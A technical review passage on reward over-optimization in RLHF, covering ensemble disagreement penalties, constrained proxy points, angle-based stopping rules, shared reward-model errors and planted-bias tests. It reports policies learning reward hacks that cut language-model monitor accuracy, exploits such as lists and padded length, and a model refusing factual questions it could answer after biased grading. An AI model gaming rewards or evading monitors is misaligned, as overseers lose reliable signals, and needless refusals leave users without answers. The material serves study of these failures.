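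*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies a similar idea to DPO, which has no separate reward model because every trained policy implies its own reward. The method uses the minimum over an ensemble.

### Reading a signal and training on it

When a developer only monitors an uncertainty signal, a low value is some evidence that the run is healthy. Once the signal is used as a penalty, training favors responses with low values, including both good responses and flawed ones that the signal can't detect.

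Suppose a policy produces 100 exploits, 90 of which raise disagreement. A penalty that eliminates 95% of those 90 leaves 4.5 of them, plus the 10 that raise no disagreement. This reduces hacking by about 85%, but the share of exploits that disagreement can detect falls from 90% to 31%. If training then reinforces the undetected exploits, that share falls further.

The measurements of Coste and colleagues fit this pattern. With noisy labels, the variance within the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. An alarm set at twice the starting variance would have sounded in the first case and stayed silent in the second. Yet PPO with the variance penalty still overoptimized somewhat when there was no KL penalty. (The variance measurements and the gold scores may come from runs with different values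 of λ.)

Zhang and colleagues report that uncertainty stayed stable under their adversarial method and rose sharply under PPO. This shows that the penalty affected the quantity it penalized, but it is weak evidence of quality, especially since they chose the penalty's strength partly by whether uncertainty stabilized late in training. The gold rewards and human judgments are much better evidence. Miao and colleagues propose using distance from the starting policy's responses for early stopping, which raises the same difficulty because they also penalize a closely related distance during training. In a run with that penalty, a low share of outliers is partly an effect of the penalty.

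The most direct measurements of how much accuracy a signal can lose come from monitors that look for reward hacking, not from ensembles. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks with known loopholes and penalized the responses that a monitor flagged. On their programming task, most runs with a simple penalty still ended in reward hacking. In three of these runs, the language model monitor's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other models not used in the training also fell by 30% to 34% on the same responses, though the margins of error are wide with only three runs.

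Monitors that were accurate before training could still be exploited. Simulated monitors that were right only 70% or 90% of the time, but made their mistakes at random, worked at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Unlike random mistakes, a real monitor's mistakes follow patterns that a policy can learn to exploit. Wong and colleagues found several ways to improve the results, but no intervention eliminated hacking without reducing performance.

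A developer who penalizes disagreement can keep a few reward models out of the reward and use them only for monitoring. The losses among the uninvolved monitors suggest that this only partly protects the signal, and it probably protects it less if the reserved models were trained on the same comparisons as the rest. The alarm threshold must also be set using trial runs with the same penalty, because a threshold from unpenalized runs will usually be too high to catch anything.

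## Measuring a limit in advance and enforcing it during training

A developer can also combine the two approaches by measuring a limit before the run and enforcing it during training. In one method, the limit is a level of proxy reward that the policy should reach but not exceed. In another, training stops once further changes to the policy bring too little proxy reward.

### Rewards with several components

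Developers often build a reward as a weighted sum of simpler ones, each measuring one aspect of quality, such as helpfulness or safety. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) explain in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* why such a composite reward makes it harder to decide when to stop. Suppose the helpfulness score stops tracking gold reward at step 300 and the safety score at step 700. A run that ends at step 300 misses the remaining improvement in safety, and one that ends at step 700 has overoptimized helpfulness for 400 steps. Different fixed weights could make both scores stop tracking gold reward at the same step, but the developer would have to search for them, and they would only suit a run of that length.

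They define a component's proxy point as the value beyond which raising the component lowers gold reward. Their method trains the policy until each component reaches its proxy point, then holds each component there.

They tested this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which had to write the next line of an everyday conversation. Both components of the reward compared GPT-2's line with the one in the real conversation. The METEOR score measures overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent score is 1 if a classifier finds that both lines have the same purpose, such as informing or asking, and 0 otherwise. Neither is a reward model trained on human comparisons.

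The gold score was the average of three other measures of overlap and three measures of diversity. Moskovitz and colleagues chose these measures so that optimizing either component too far would lower the gold score, not to imitate human judgment. In one test conversation, a doctor tells a patient with a sore throat that an examination is necessary. One policy replied with "What's wrong with your food?", which got the second-highest gold score among the replies from six policies. The experiment can therefore show whether the method keeps a policy near a known peak, but not whether people would prefer the results.

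### How components move each other's proxy points

To find the proxy points, the team trained ten policies with PPO and no KL penalty, five on each component alone. For both components, the gold score rose and then fell. But a proxy point found this way may be wrong once training raises both component scores together.

For example, let x and y be the gains in two component scores, and suppose that

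gold reward = 6x + 6y − x² − y² − xy

The last term represents a weakness that both components have, such as a preference for long answers, which does more harm when both scores are high. If y stays at 0, gold reward peaks at x = 3, where it is 9. By symmetry, it also peaks at y = 3 if x stays at 0. But if training raises both scores to 3, gold reward is also 9, so raising the second score adds nothing. The joint peak is at x = 2 and y = 2, where gold reward is 12. If the last term were +xy, so that each component made up for a flaw in the other, the joint peak would be at x = 6 and y = 6, and limits of 3 would stop training far too early.

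Moskovitz and colleagues looked for the joint peak by fitting gold score as a degree-10 polynomial in the two component scores, using measurements from all ten runs. They ignored regions with few measurements and took the highest point on the rest of the fitted surface. This point differed from the two proxy points they had found separately, and limits based on it gave better gold scores.

No run had reached the joint peak, so its location is a prediction from the fitted surface. By default, the team measured the gold score 20 times per run, or 200 times in all. In the 2024 version of the paper, Moskovitz and colleagues report that the surface kept its basic shape with only five measurements per run, or 50 in all. However, a polynomial of degree 10 in two variables has up to 66 coefficients, and 50 measurements can't determine them all. A simpler surface would be safer with so few data.

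### Holding each score at its limit

The researchers compared ordinary PPO with four ways of using the proxy points.

| Method | What training aims for | Limit on each component |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | Highest weighted sum of scores, with a KL penalty | None |
| Target-seeking | Smallest weighted squared distance from the proxy points | None |
| Lower limits | Staying close to the starting policy | At least its proxy point |
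| Upper limits | Highest weighted sum of scores | At most its proxy point |
| Exact limits | Staying close to the starting policy | Equal to its proxy point |

With exact limits, the aim is to reach every proxy point with as little KL divergence from the starting policy as possible. The limits force the policy to change, since without them, leaving it untrained would minimize the divergence.

A standard way to enforce such limits is to give each one an adjustable weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. If vᵢ is the policy's average score on component i, cᵢ is its proxy point and μᵢ is its multiplier, the policy maximizes

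−KL(π ‖ π₀) + sum of μᵢ (vᵢ − cᵢ)

and after each batch the multipliers change according to

new μᵢ = μᵢ + η (cᵢ − vᵢ)

where η sets how fast they adjust. Take a proxy point of 0.48 and η = 5. At an average score of 0.38, the multiplier rises by 0.5. At 0.46 it rises by only 0.1, and at 0.50 it falls by 0.1. The component's weight thus grows more slowly as the score nears the limit and shrinks once the score has passed it. With exact limits, the multiplier can even become negative, and training then pushes the score back down. With lower limits it can't fall below zero, so nothing stops a score from drifting upward while training raises another.

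If the multipliers settle, they also show how expensive each limit is. Raising cᵢ by 0.01 would take about 0.01 × μᵢ more nats.

In practice, noise can make the multipliers swing widely. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore passed them through a function that keeps them between −1 and 1 for exact limits, or between 0 and 1 for lower limits. Staying close to the starting policy got the remaining weight, which with two components is

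2 − (first bounded multiplier) − (second bounded multiplier)

With bounded multipliers of 0.9 and 0.3, this weight is 0.8. If both multipliers fall to 0, the weight rises to 2, and training pulls the policy back toward its starting point until a score drops below its limit.

Developers can enforce a KL budget in nearly the same way. Many PPO implementations raise the penalty coefficient β when the policy has moved further than a target and lower it otherwise:

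new β = β (1 + η e), where e = (KL − target)/target, kept between −0.2 and 0.2

If η is 0.1, β changes by at most 2% per update, so KL can exceed the target for some time before the penalty lowers it. A developer who needs a hard limit should also end the run when KL reaches that limit.

### What the constraints achieved

The team trained every method for 128,000 steps with five random seeds. The main limits were 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR. To make the comparison fair, the team gave ordinary PPO and the target-seeking method ten preliminary runs each to find good weights, the same number it had used to find the proxy points.

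Exact and lower limits gave the best gold scores, with exact limits slightly ahead at the end. With lower limits, the intent score rose past its proxy point, which may explain the difference. Upper limits did worse, probably because the objective pushed the scores up while the constraints pushed them down, and the weights oscillated.

Moving both limits by 10% in either direction reduced the final gold score. With lower limits, the policy improved faster at first but leveled off too soon. With higher limits, training put no weight on staying close to the starting policy and overoptimized both components. But a 10% change is large on this scale. In the runs trained on intent alone, the plotted intent scores range from about 0.44 to 0.50, and raising the limit by 10% puts it at 0.53.

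Adjustable weights should also make the length of the run matter less, because training stops pushing a score once it reaches its limit. The team tested this by training ordinary PPO and the exact-limit method for three times as long with three seeds, and the constrained runs were more stable. But the 2024 version reports that one of the three constrained runs became unstable after about twice the usual length, when its METEOR score fell below the limit and its gold score also dropped. The theory allows for this because it guarantees that the average of the policies and multipliers over training will converge, not that the final policy will be good. A run with enforced limits therefore still needs an end date or a check that the scores are holding steady.

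### Searching for the limits during one run

Ten preliminary runs take a lot of compute, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tried to find the proxy points during a single run. They used the Nelder–Mead method, which searches for a function's highest point without using its slope. With two components, the method keeps three candidate pairs of limits, which form a triangle. The training process moves the policy to each pair with the exact-limit method and measures the gold score there.

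The search then replaces the worst pair. Suppose the worst is (0.40, 0.16) and the other two are (0.44, 0.18) and (0.44, 0.20), with intent first. The midpoint of the better two is (0.44, 0.19), and reflecting the worst pair through it gives (0.48, 0.22). If the reflected pair is the best so far, the search also tries going twice as far from the midpoint, to (0.52, 0.25). If the reflected pair is bad, the search tries (0.42, 0.175), halfway between the midpoint and the old pair. If that is also bad, the search keeps the best of the three original pairs and moves the other two toward it.

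Some pairs cannot be reached, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. The team therefore started the triangle near the initial policy's scores and allowed each pair at most one eighth of the run.

The search took 256,000 steps and about 20 hours on one GPU. Ordinary PPO took about 1.4 million steps, counting ten tuning runs and the final one. The search still reached strong gold scores. In the 2024 version, Moskovitz and colleagues added a third component, BLEU, which measures overlap in short word sequences. With three seeds, the search again beat ordinary PPO and used a third of the steps. (BLEU was also one of the six measures in the gold score, so in this test the proxy contained part of the gold standard.)

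Moskovitz and colleagues caution that few pairs of limits are reachable in this task, so the first triangle may already have contained a good one. One search stopped at a local peak while another found the highest point on the fitted surface. The search measures the gold score only when the policy reaches each new pair, so it can also miss a region with a high gold score that the policy passes through on the way.

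This variant needs gold measurements throughout the run, so it gives up the main advantage of a limit measured in advance. A developer who can collect those measurements could also use them to choose the best checkpoint of an ordinary run.

### A budget measured in reward

A proxy point is a fixed budget in units of proxy reward. With a single component, the connection to the budgets in earlier sections is exact. Among all policies with average score c, the one closest to the starting policy is

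π(y|x) proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp( μ r(x, y) )

which is also the ideal result of training with a KL penalty of β = 1/μ. In this case, setting a limit on the reward just picks a β automatically, and every such limit corresponds to a limit in nats. With several components the method does more, because it also chooses their relative weights.

Like any budget in proxy reward, the limit applies to only one reward model. It also restricts the policy's average proxy reward, but not how the policy obtains it. If an exploit raises the score with a smaller increase in KL than better answers would require, the exact-limit method favors the exploit.

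Finding the limit also takes gold measurements, and Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that all their methods depend on them. They suggest pausing training occasionally to get these measurements from human evaluators or another AI model. At the earlier figure of 2,500 human comparisons per checkpoint, their 200 measurements would take 500,000 comparisons. Five measurements per run would still take 125,000, about twice as many as Stiennon and colleagues released for training their reward model.

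Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, reimplemented the constrained method for a single learned reward model. They too located the proxy point by plotting gold scores. They object that such limits keep the policy near its starting point regardless of where the reward model is accurate, which can prevent the policy from finding better answers further away.

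As an alternative, they check whether a response contains any token that has zero probability, given the preceding text, under a model of the reward model's training data. They compared responses generated during training with the starting policy's responses to the same prompts. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs without such tokens and 58.1% of pairs with them. Their training method assigns these tokens the lowest possible value and leaves the others alone, so it needs no proxy point. However, language models give nearly every token some probability, so in practice a developer has to choose a cutoff below which a token counts as impossible, and that cutoff is another limit that needs checking.

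### A rule based on the angle between rewards

Another hybrid needs no gold measurements during the run, provided the developer knows in advance how much the proxy can differ from the true reward. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive it from the geometry of policies. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.)

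The simplest case is a single prompt with a fixed set of responses. Here, a policy is a list of probabilities, one for each response, and its average reward is the dot product of that list with the list of the responses' rewards. With three responses, the possible policies form a triangle, and each corner is a policy that always gives the same response. For tasks with many steps, the list instead records how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The possible lists again form a shape with flat sides, and the average reward is again a dot product.

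If training always moves the policy in the direction that raises proxy reward fastest, it can at first move straight toward higher proxy reward. When some response reaches probability zero, the policy has hit a side of the shape and has to continue along that side. The new direction points less directly toward higher proxy reward, so each unit of movement raises proxy reward by less. Every further turn reduces the gain again.

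The true reward also defines a direction. Let θ be the largest possible angle between this direction and the proxy's, ignoring any part of the rewards that no policy can affect. An angle of 0 means both rewards rank all policies identically. For a single prompt, the cosine of the angle is the ordinary correlation between the two rewards, weighting every possible response equally. 30° corresponds to a correlation of 0.87, and 60° to 0.5.

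Now let φ be the angle between the policy's movement and the proxy. In the worst case, the true reward lies on the opposite side of the proxy from the movement, at an angle of φ + θ. As long as φ + θ is less than 90°, the movement raises the true reward no matter where within the allowed angle it lies. Since the proxy gain per unit of movement is the proxy's norm (its length as a vector) times cos φ, and cos φ equals sin θ exactly when φ + θ is 90°, the rule is to stop before the first step for which

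(gain in proxy reward) / (distance the policy moves) < sin θ × (norm of the proxy)

Suppose the proxy has norm 1 and the developer is confident that θ is at most 30°. The threshold is then sin 30° = 0.5. If three successive steps would bring proxy gains of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 per unit of movement, the developer stops after the second. The table also gives the possible change in true reward per unit of movement, assuming the true reward has norm 1 too.

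| Step | Proxy gain | Angle φ | True gain, worst case | True gain, best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 26° | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 53° | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 66° | −0.11 | 0.80 |

This follows the corollary in the paper. The printed pseudocode appears to have the inequality reversed. If so, it would continue only while the gain was below the threshold, and this run would end before the first step.

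Karwowski and colleagues prove that the true reward never falls under the rule if θ is large enough. If the proxy gain per unit of movement also keeps decreasing, the stopping point has the highest guaranteed true reward of any policy in the run. Otherwise, the rule may stop at a worse point, but the true reward still doesn't fall.

They also derive a penalty from the same geometry, which looks for the best guaranteed result among all policies and not only those along one training path. It subtracts from the proxy reward

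tan θ × (norm of the proxy) × (part of the policy's vector perpendicular to the proxy)

At 30° and norm 1, each unit of the perpendicular part costs 0.58.

### What the guarantee costs

In the example, the rule skips a third step that could lower the true reward by 0.11 per unit of movement but could also raise it by 0.80. If the difference between the rewards pointed in a random direction and there were many possible responses, the third step would most likely raise the true reward by about 0.35. The rule is designed for the worst case, so it gives up many improvements to avoid a few losses.

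Karwowski and colleagues measured this loss in small simulated environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, random environments with up to 512 states, and branching trees. In each, they drew two random reward functions, used the first as the true reward, and made ten proxies by mixing in increasing amounts of the second. They then trained policies at different strengths of optimization and recorded whether the true reward rose and then fell. This produced 30,400 data points.

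The true reward dropped from its peak in 19.3% of the experiments without the stopping rule and in none with it. This confirms the theorem more than it tests the rule's practical value, because the researchers had constructed both the true and proxy rewards and could calculate the angle between them.

On average, the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. The losses were smaller when θ was small. The rule eliminated missed stops by allowing many false stops, including in runs where the true reward would never have dropped.

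A rough calculation of when that is worthwhile assumes that drops are equally common in every environment and that the loss is relative to the best point of each run. Even with an average loss of 10%, the rule would do better than full optimization only if the drops averaged more than half of the reward (0.10/0.193 = 0.52). With an average loss of 44%, it could never do better on average. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly for cases where avoiding a decline is essential.

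### When the assumed angle is wrong

The guarantee depends entirely on θ. In the three-step example, the choice of θ determines the stopping point as follows.

| Assumed θ | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.34 | Takes all three steps |
| 30° | 0.50 | Stops before step 3 |
| 45° | 0.71 | Stops before step 2 |
| 70° | 0.94 | Stops before step 1 |

If the true angle is 30° and the developer assumes 45°, the run ends too early but safely. If the developer assumes 20°, the run continues to the third step, which may lower the true reward. Proxy reward keeps rising, so the developer can't detect the mistake from measurements during the run. According to Karwowski and colleagues, underestimating the angle can, in the worst case, lower the true reward as much as training with no stopping rule.

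They suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data and how the reward model learns, or directly from expert judgments or another expensive measure of true reward. A direct estimate again requires gold measurements in advance, and it depends heavily on which responses are measured. In the earlier example, a policy has two common responses and a rare one that the proxy overrates. Their true rewards are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the proxy scores them 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7.

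A developer who samples responses from this policy and compares the two rewards will find a correlation of 0.83 and estimate θ as 34°. But θ is defined by counting all responses equally, however rare they are. Counted that way, the correlation is −0.22 and the angle is 103°, so no amount of optimization is guaranteed to be safe. With θ set to 34°, the rule allows training to eliminate the second response and make the third much more common. The average true reward falls from 0.74 to 0.69 before the rule stops the run. Full optimization would have lowered it to 0.4, so the rule limits the decline but doesn't prevent it.

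The rule is also hard to apply to a language model because the number of possible responses is enormous. Karwowski and colleagues propose estimating the policy's vector from samples, but note that this may take a lot of computation and be noisy. The proxy's norm is another problem because it includes the scores of every possible response, even those the policy never produces. Suppose the policy only ever produces 100 of 10,000 possible responses, and scores vary about as much among those 100 as among all the others. Shifting probability among the 100 can then bring a gain per unit of movement of at most about a tenth of the norm, because √(100/10,000) = 0.1. Unless the developer can show that θ is below about 6°, the rule stops the run before it begins. Restricting the calculation to the 100 responses avoids this, but the guarantee then doesn't cover any new responses that training introduces.

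## Testing for errors that all the reward models share

A stopping rule or penalty based on disagreement among reward models can't respond to an exploit that raises all their scores by the same amount. Experiments with human preference data suggest that reward models often make the same mistakes, even when developers build them to be different.

### Varying the pretraining

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared two kinds of ensemble. In a fine-tuning ensemble, all five reward models start from the same pretrained language model and differ only in the random seed for fine-tuning, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments. In a pretraining ensemble, each starts from a different pretrained model.

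To build both kinds, the team pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five runs differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. The team then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without factual errors.

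The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. The largest ones agreed with human labels on Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Optimization exposed differences between them. When one of these reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, its own average score rose by 2.21 over a random summary. Reward models with the same pretraining scored the same picks 1.96 higher, and those with different pretraining only 1.68 higher. The overestimate was therefore 0.53 points when measured against models with different pretraining, but only 0.25 points against models with the same pretraining.

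Pretraining ensembles also chose better responses. The table shows how often a larger T5 reward model preferred the selected response to one from the starting policy. The reward models used for selection had 3 billion parameters each, and the proxy reward was the ensemble's mean.

| Proxy reward | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
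| Fine-tuning ensemble | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretraining ensemble | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The mean usually did as well as any other way of combining the scores, and the minimum generally did worse. In reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty, the larger reward model's scores sometimes fell while the proxy reward rose. This happened most often with single reward models. With pretraining ensembles, it happened only at the smallest size.

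On the news task, ensembles helped little and the kind of ensemble hardly mattered. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that very short summaries could easily get high scores from every reward model for factual accuracy.

### Exploits that survived the ensemble

The team looked through the outputs of trained policies and found five exploits that even pretraining ensembles didn't prevent. To check whether the same exploits worked on every member of an ensemble, the team trained one policy against the ensemble's mean score and others against its individual members.

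On the dialogue task, about half of the answers became lists, although only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post. Labelers had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, but nothing in the data came close to these levels. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

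Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that all the members rewarded these features. The evidence for lists is weaker because only three of the five members produced a policy that used them about half the time. The team also judged the features to be exploits mainly by how far they exceeded their levels in the preference data, so the experiment doesn't measure how much each one reduced quality.

The preference data explain why the reward models in the ensemble could agree. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so training on the data would not teach a reward model to penalize lists. None of the answers came from a policy that wrote lists half the time, so the reward models had to extrapolate, and they did so in the same direction. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well for responses that are hard to classify as preferred or rejected, but to underestimate it for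 responses far from the training data.

### Shared and individual error

A small-scale preprint from August 2026, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, works out what disagreement can and can't measure. Put the scores of k reward models on a common scale, and write model j's score for a response as

score = q + c + uⱼ

where q is the true quality, c is the error that all the models share, and uⱼ is model j's individual error. Suppose the errors average zero and the individual errors are unrelated to each other and to c. Averaging the scores cancels part of the individual errors but leaves c unchanged. Disagreement compares each score with the ensemble's mean, and c drops out of that difference completely. This gives

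error variance of the mean = Var(c) + Var(u)/k

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (k − 1)/k

where disagreement is the variance across the models' scores, as in earlier sections.

If each model's total error has variance 1 and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, then Var(c) = ρ and Var(u) = 1 − ρ. The effective number of models is the number with completely independent errors whose mean would be equally accurate:

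effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For five reward models, the formulas give:

| Error correlation | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

The error variance of the ensemble's mean and the disagreement among its models always add up to 1, so as more of the error becomes shared, the mean gets less reliable and the disagreement that should warn of this shrinks. Adding models barely helps, because at a correlation of 0.65 even an infinitely large ensemble is only as accurate as 1/0.65 ≈ 1.5 independent models.

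The total error may also grow during training. If the policy finds an exploit that works on all the reward models, and this raises Var(c) from 0 to 1 while Var(u) stays at 1, the error variance of the mean rises from 0.20 to 1.20 but disagreement stays at 0.80.

Optimization makes the remaining error more harmful because it selects responses that the ensemble overrates. If v is the error variance of the mean and the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, then the best of n responses is overrated on average by at most

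√(2v log n)

For the best of 32, the limit is 1.2 points when the errors are independent and 2.2 points at a correlation of 0.65. In simulations with normally distributed errors, the overestimate never exceeded 56% of the limit.

### Scores alone can't reveal shared error

One might hope that a better statistic than disagreement could find shared error in the scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can. Let eⱼ be model j's total error, and let h be any function of the prompt and response. If the true quality were q + h instead of q, and the errors were eⱼ − h instead of eⱼ, every score would be the same:

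(q + h) + (eⱼ − h) = q + eⱼ

For example, let h be −1 for lists and 0 for all other responses. Then the scores are the same whether the reward models score lists correctly or all overrate them by one point. Any quantity computed from the scores, such as the variance or the minimum, is also the same. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs a measurement from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors behave.

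### What real ensembles are worth

Afrin and Shihab also estimated the effective number for an ensemble of four reward models from three model families. It was about 1.5 on responses from each of two small language models.

This estimate treated the scores of another reward model, the gold model, as the true quality, which can bias the result in either direction. Random noise in the gold score enters every model's estimated error in the same way, so it looks like shared error and makes the effective number too low. In one simulation, adding noise with variance 1 to the gold score raised an ensemble's apparent error variance from 0.63 to 1.63. But if the gold model makes the same mistakes as the ensemble, subtracting its score removes them, and the effective number comes out too high.

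Using two gold measures with unrelated errors solves the noise problem. The developer subtracts each gold score from the ensemble's mean and calculates the covariance of the two differences. Noise in one gold measure affects only one of the differences, so it averages out, and in the simulation this method gave 0.62. Finding two suitable gold measures is harder in practice. Scores from two reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

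Another audit used math problems with known answers, which made the gold measure exact. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 responses to each of 120 test problems, and five reward models scored them. Choosing the response with the highest mean score solved 10.0% of the problems, while perfect selection would have solved about 37%. Five other rules, including the minimum score and a disagreement penalty, solved between 7.5% and 10.8%, and none was clearly better or worse than the mean. Only 3% of the generated responses were correct, which makes differences between the rules hard to detect.

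The preprint also proposes a certificate, an upper limit on the ensemble's error variance that holds with a chosen probability. When the researchers calculated it from 80 pairs of responses, the variance estimate was typically about 0.017, but the margin for sampling error was 0.61. The certificate was valid but uninformative, because it allowed errors as large as the scoring scale permits. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it 36-fold, to the size of the estimate, would take about 1,300 times as many pairs, or roughly 100,000.

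Panels of language models that act as judges have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the majority label from 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent judges

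All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of these unanimous answers were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Choosing judges from different developers made little difference, and each of the three pairs with the most similar errors consisted of judges from different developers. Asking the judges to reason before answering slightly increased the correlation between their errors.

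Some of this correlation could come from ambiguous items, where the majority label is doubtful. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 independent judges. It was worth 2.0 on a separate test of choosing the better of two responses, which is closer to what a reward model does.

Using newer models may not reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. The correlation also appears outside classification. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' errors in forecasting real events had an average correlation of 0.77, although part of this may come from surprising events that no forecaster could have predicted.

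### Shared errors during training

These measurements used fixed sets of items or responses, whereas *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy trained against a varied group of evaluators. A 4-billion-parameter model solved math problems, and four language models from different developers, one of them the model in training, each estimated the probability that a solution was correct. The reward was the average of the logarithms of their estimates. Accuracy improved at first and then fell while the reward kept rising, as it had with a single evaluator. The policy had learned patterns of reasoning that most evaluators accepted even when the answer was wrong.

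Judges can also share a tendency to reject good answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A correct answer was supposed to earn 1 point, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. In most runs, a language model judge graded the answers without access to the correct ones.

The judges doubted answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers of this kind that came up in training. The researchers then tested a trained model with 8 billion parameters on questions about former capitals that never appeared in training. It said "I don't know" to 98% of the ones it could answer before training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it still gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

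A vote among judges didn't prevent this. When one of four judges from different developers rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. Training on the majority vote of five judges removed 85% and 95% of the known former capitals in the two models tested.

### Planting a known bias

A developer can test whether a stopping rule would catch a shared error by deliberately introducing such an error. The developer chooses a feature that is easy to detect and unrelated to quality, such as a fixed closing phrase, and relabels enough comparisons that responses with the phrase tend to win. After training every reward model in the ensemble on the altered labels, the developer trains a policy against the ensemble and records the reward models' disagreement, the share of responses with the phrase, and a gold score that the phrase doesn't affect.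 The rule passes if it stops the run before the phrase becomes common.

Two control runs help interpret the result. The first uses unaltered labels to check whether the rule also stops healthy training. In the second, only four of the five reward models learn the bias. If the phrase raises those four scores by δ, it adds 0.16δ² to the variance across the five models. A disagreement rule that misses this bias is therefore too insensitive even for errors that are not fully shared.

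If the policy never produces the planted feature before training, it can't learn to exploit that feature, and the test will seem to succeed. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* multiplied how often the policy produced each pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. This product identified the first exploit in all 12 main runs where one took hold, while the acceptance rate alone identified it in only 6. Multiplying how often the policy produces a pattern by how often all the reward models accept it can help a developer decide which known flaws to test first.

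Adding the same bonus directly to every reward model's score is simpler, but the bonus then can't affect how much the models disagree, whatever the policy does. This version is useful for testing other signals, such as the share of responses that are far from anything the starting policy wrote.

Yue and Vance planted errors more selectively to prove what had caused the refusals. They copied one judge's decisions, changed only those on the 12 former capitals, and kept everything else the same. When the grader accepted all 12 answers, the 8-billion-parameter model refused to answer on 5% of the former capitals it knew. When the grader rejected all 12, the model refused on 90%. Biased grading on fewer than 2% of the 750 training questions was enough to cause the refusals.

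Planting a bias tests the stopping rule only against similar errors. If the rule passes a test where the planted bias favors a closing phrase, that is weak evidence that it would catch a subtle factual error.

### Checking the optimized responses

Finding errors that nobody planted requires gold measurements on responses from the optimized policy. An exact checker is best if the task allows one, and otherwise people can label a sample. The most informative responses are those with a high mean score and low disagreement across the ensemble, because if many of them are bad, the reward models share an error. With 300 labels, an error rate near the 9% that Kohli found has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points.

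The developer should also break the results down by type of prompt. In Yue and Vance's experiments, models trained with a judge refused to give about as many known answers overall as models with the same refusal rate that were trained with random rejections. Neither accuracy nor the refusal rate showed that one category had almost disappeared.

The developer can use the same gold measurements to estimate how strongly the reward models' errors correlate. To do this, the developer subtracts the gold score for each response from each reward model's score, removes each model's average error for that prompt, and correlates the remaining errors across models. Ordinary data can give a misleadingly low correlation because they may contain few examples of the shared error.

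Suppose five reward models have individual errors with variance 1, and all five overrate lists by 2 points. As the share of lists grows, the results change as follows.

| Share of lists | Error correlation | Effective number | Average overestimate | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.23 | 2.6 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.7 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0 | 5.0 | 2.00 | 0.80 |

When 8% of responses are lists, as in the preference data of Eisenstein and colleagues, the problem looks moderate. At 50%, the ensemble is equivalent to fewer than two independent models. In the last row, every response is a list, so the shared error is the same for all of them and no longer contributes to the correlation. The ensemble therefore looks perfect just when every response exploits the error. The developer therefore also has to track the average overestimate relative to its value for the starting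 policy.

### In defense of ensembles

An ensemble is still preferable to a single reward model when its members share errors, because a single model has the same shared error plus all of its individual error, and offers no disagreement to monitor. In Afrin and Shihab's math audit, an ensemble of five reward models selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average, and it overrated its selections less.

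Kohli emphasizes that the panel of nine did no better than its best judge: the panel was right 72.0% of the time on the main dataset, and the best judge 71.8%. But a developer needs gold labels to know which judge is best. Compared with picking a judge at random, using the panel raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 points, from 67.5%.

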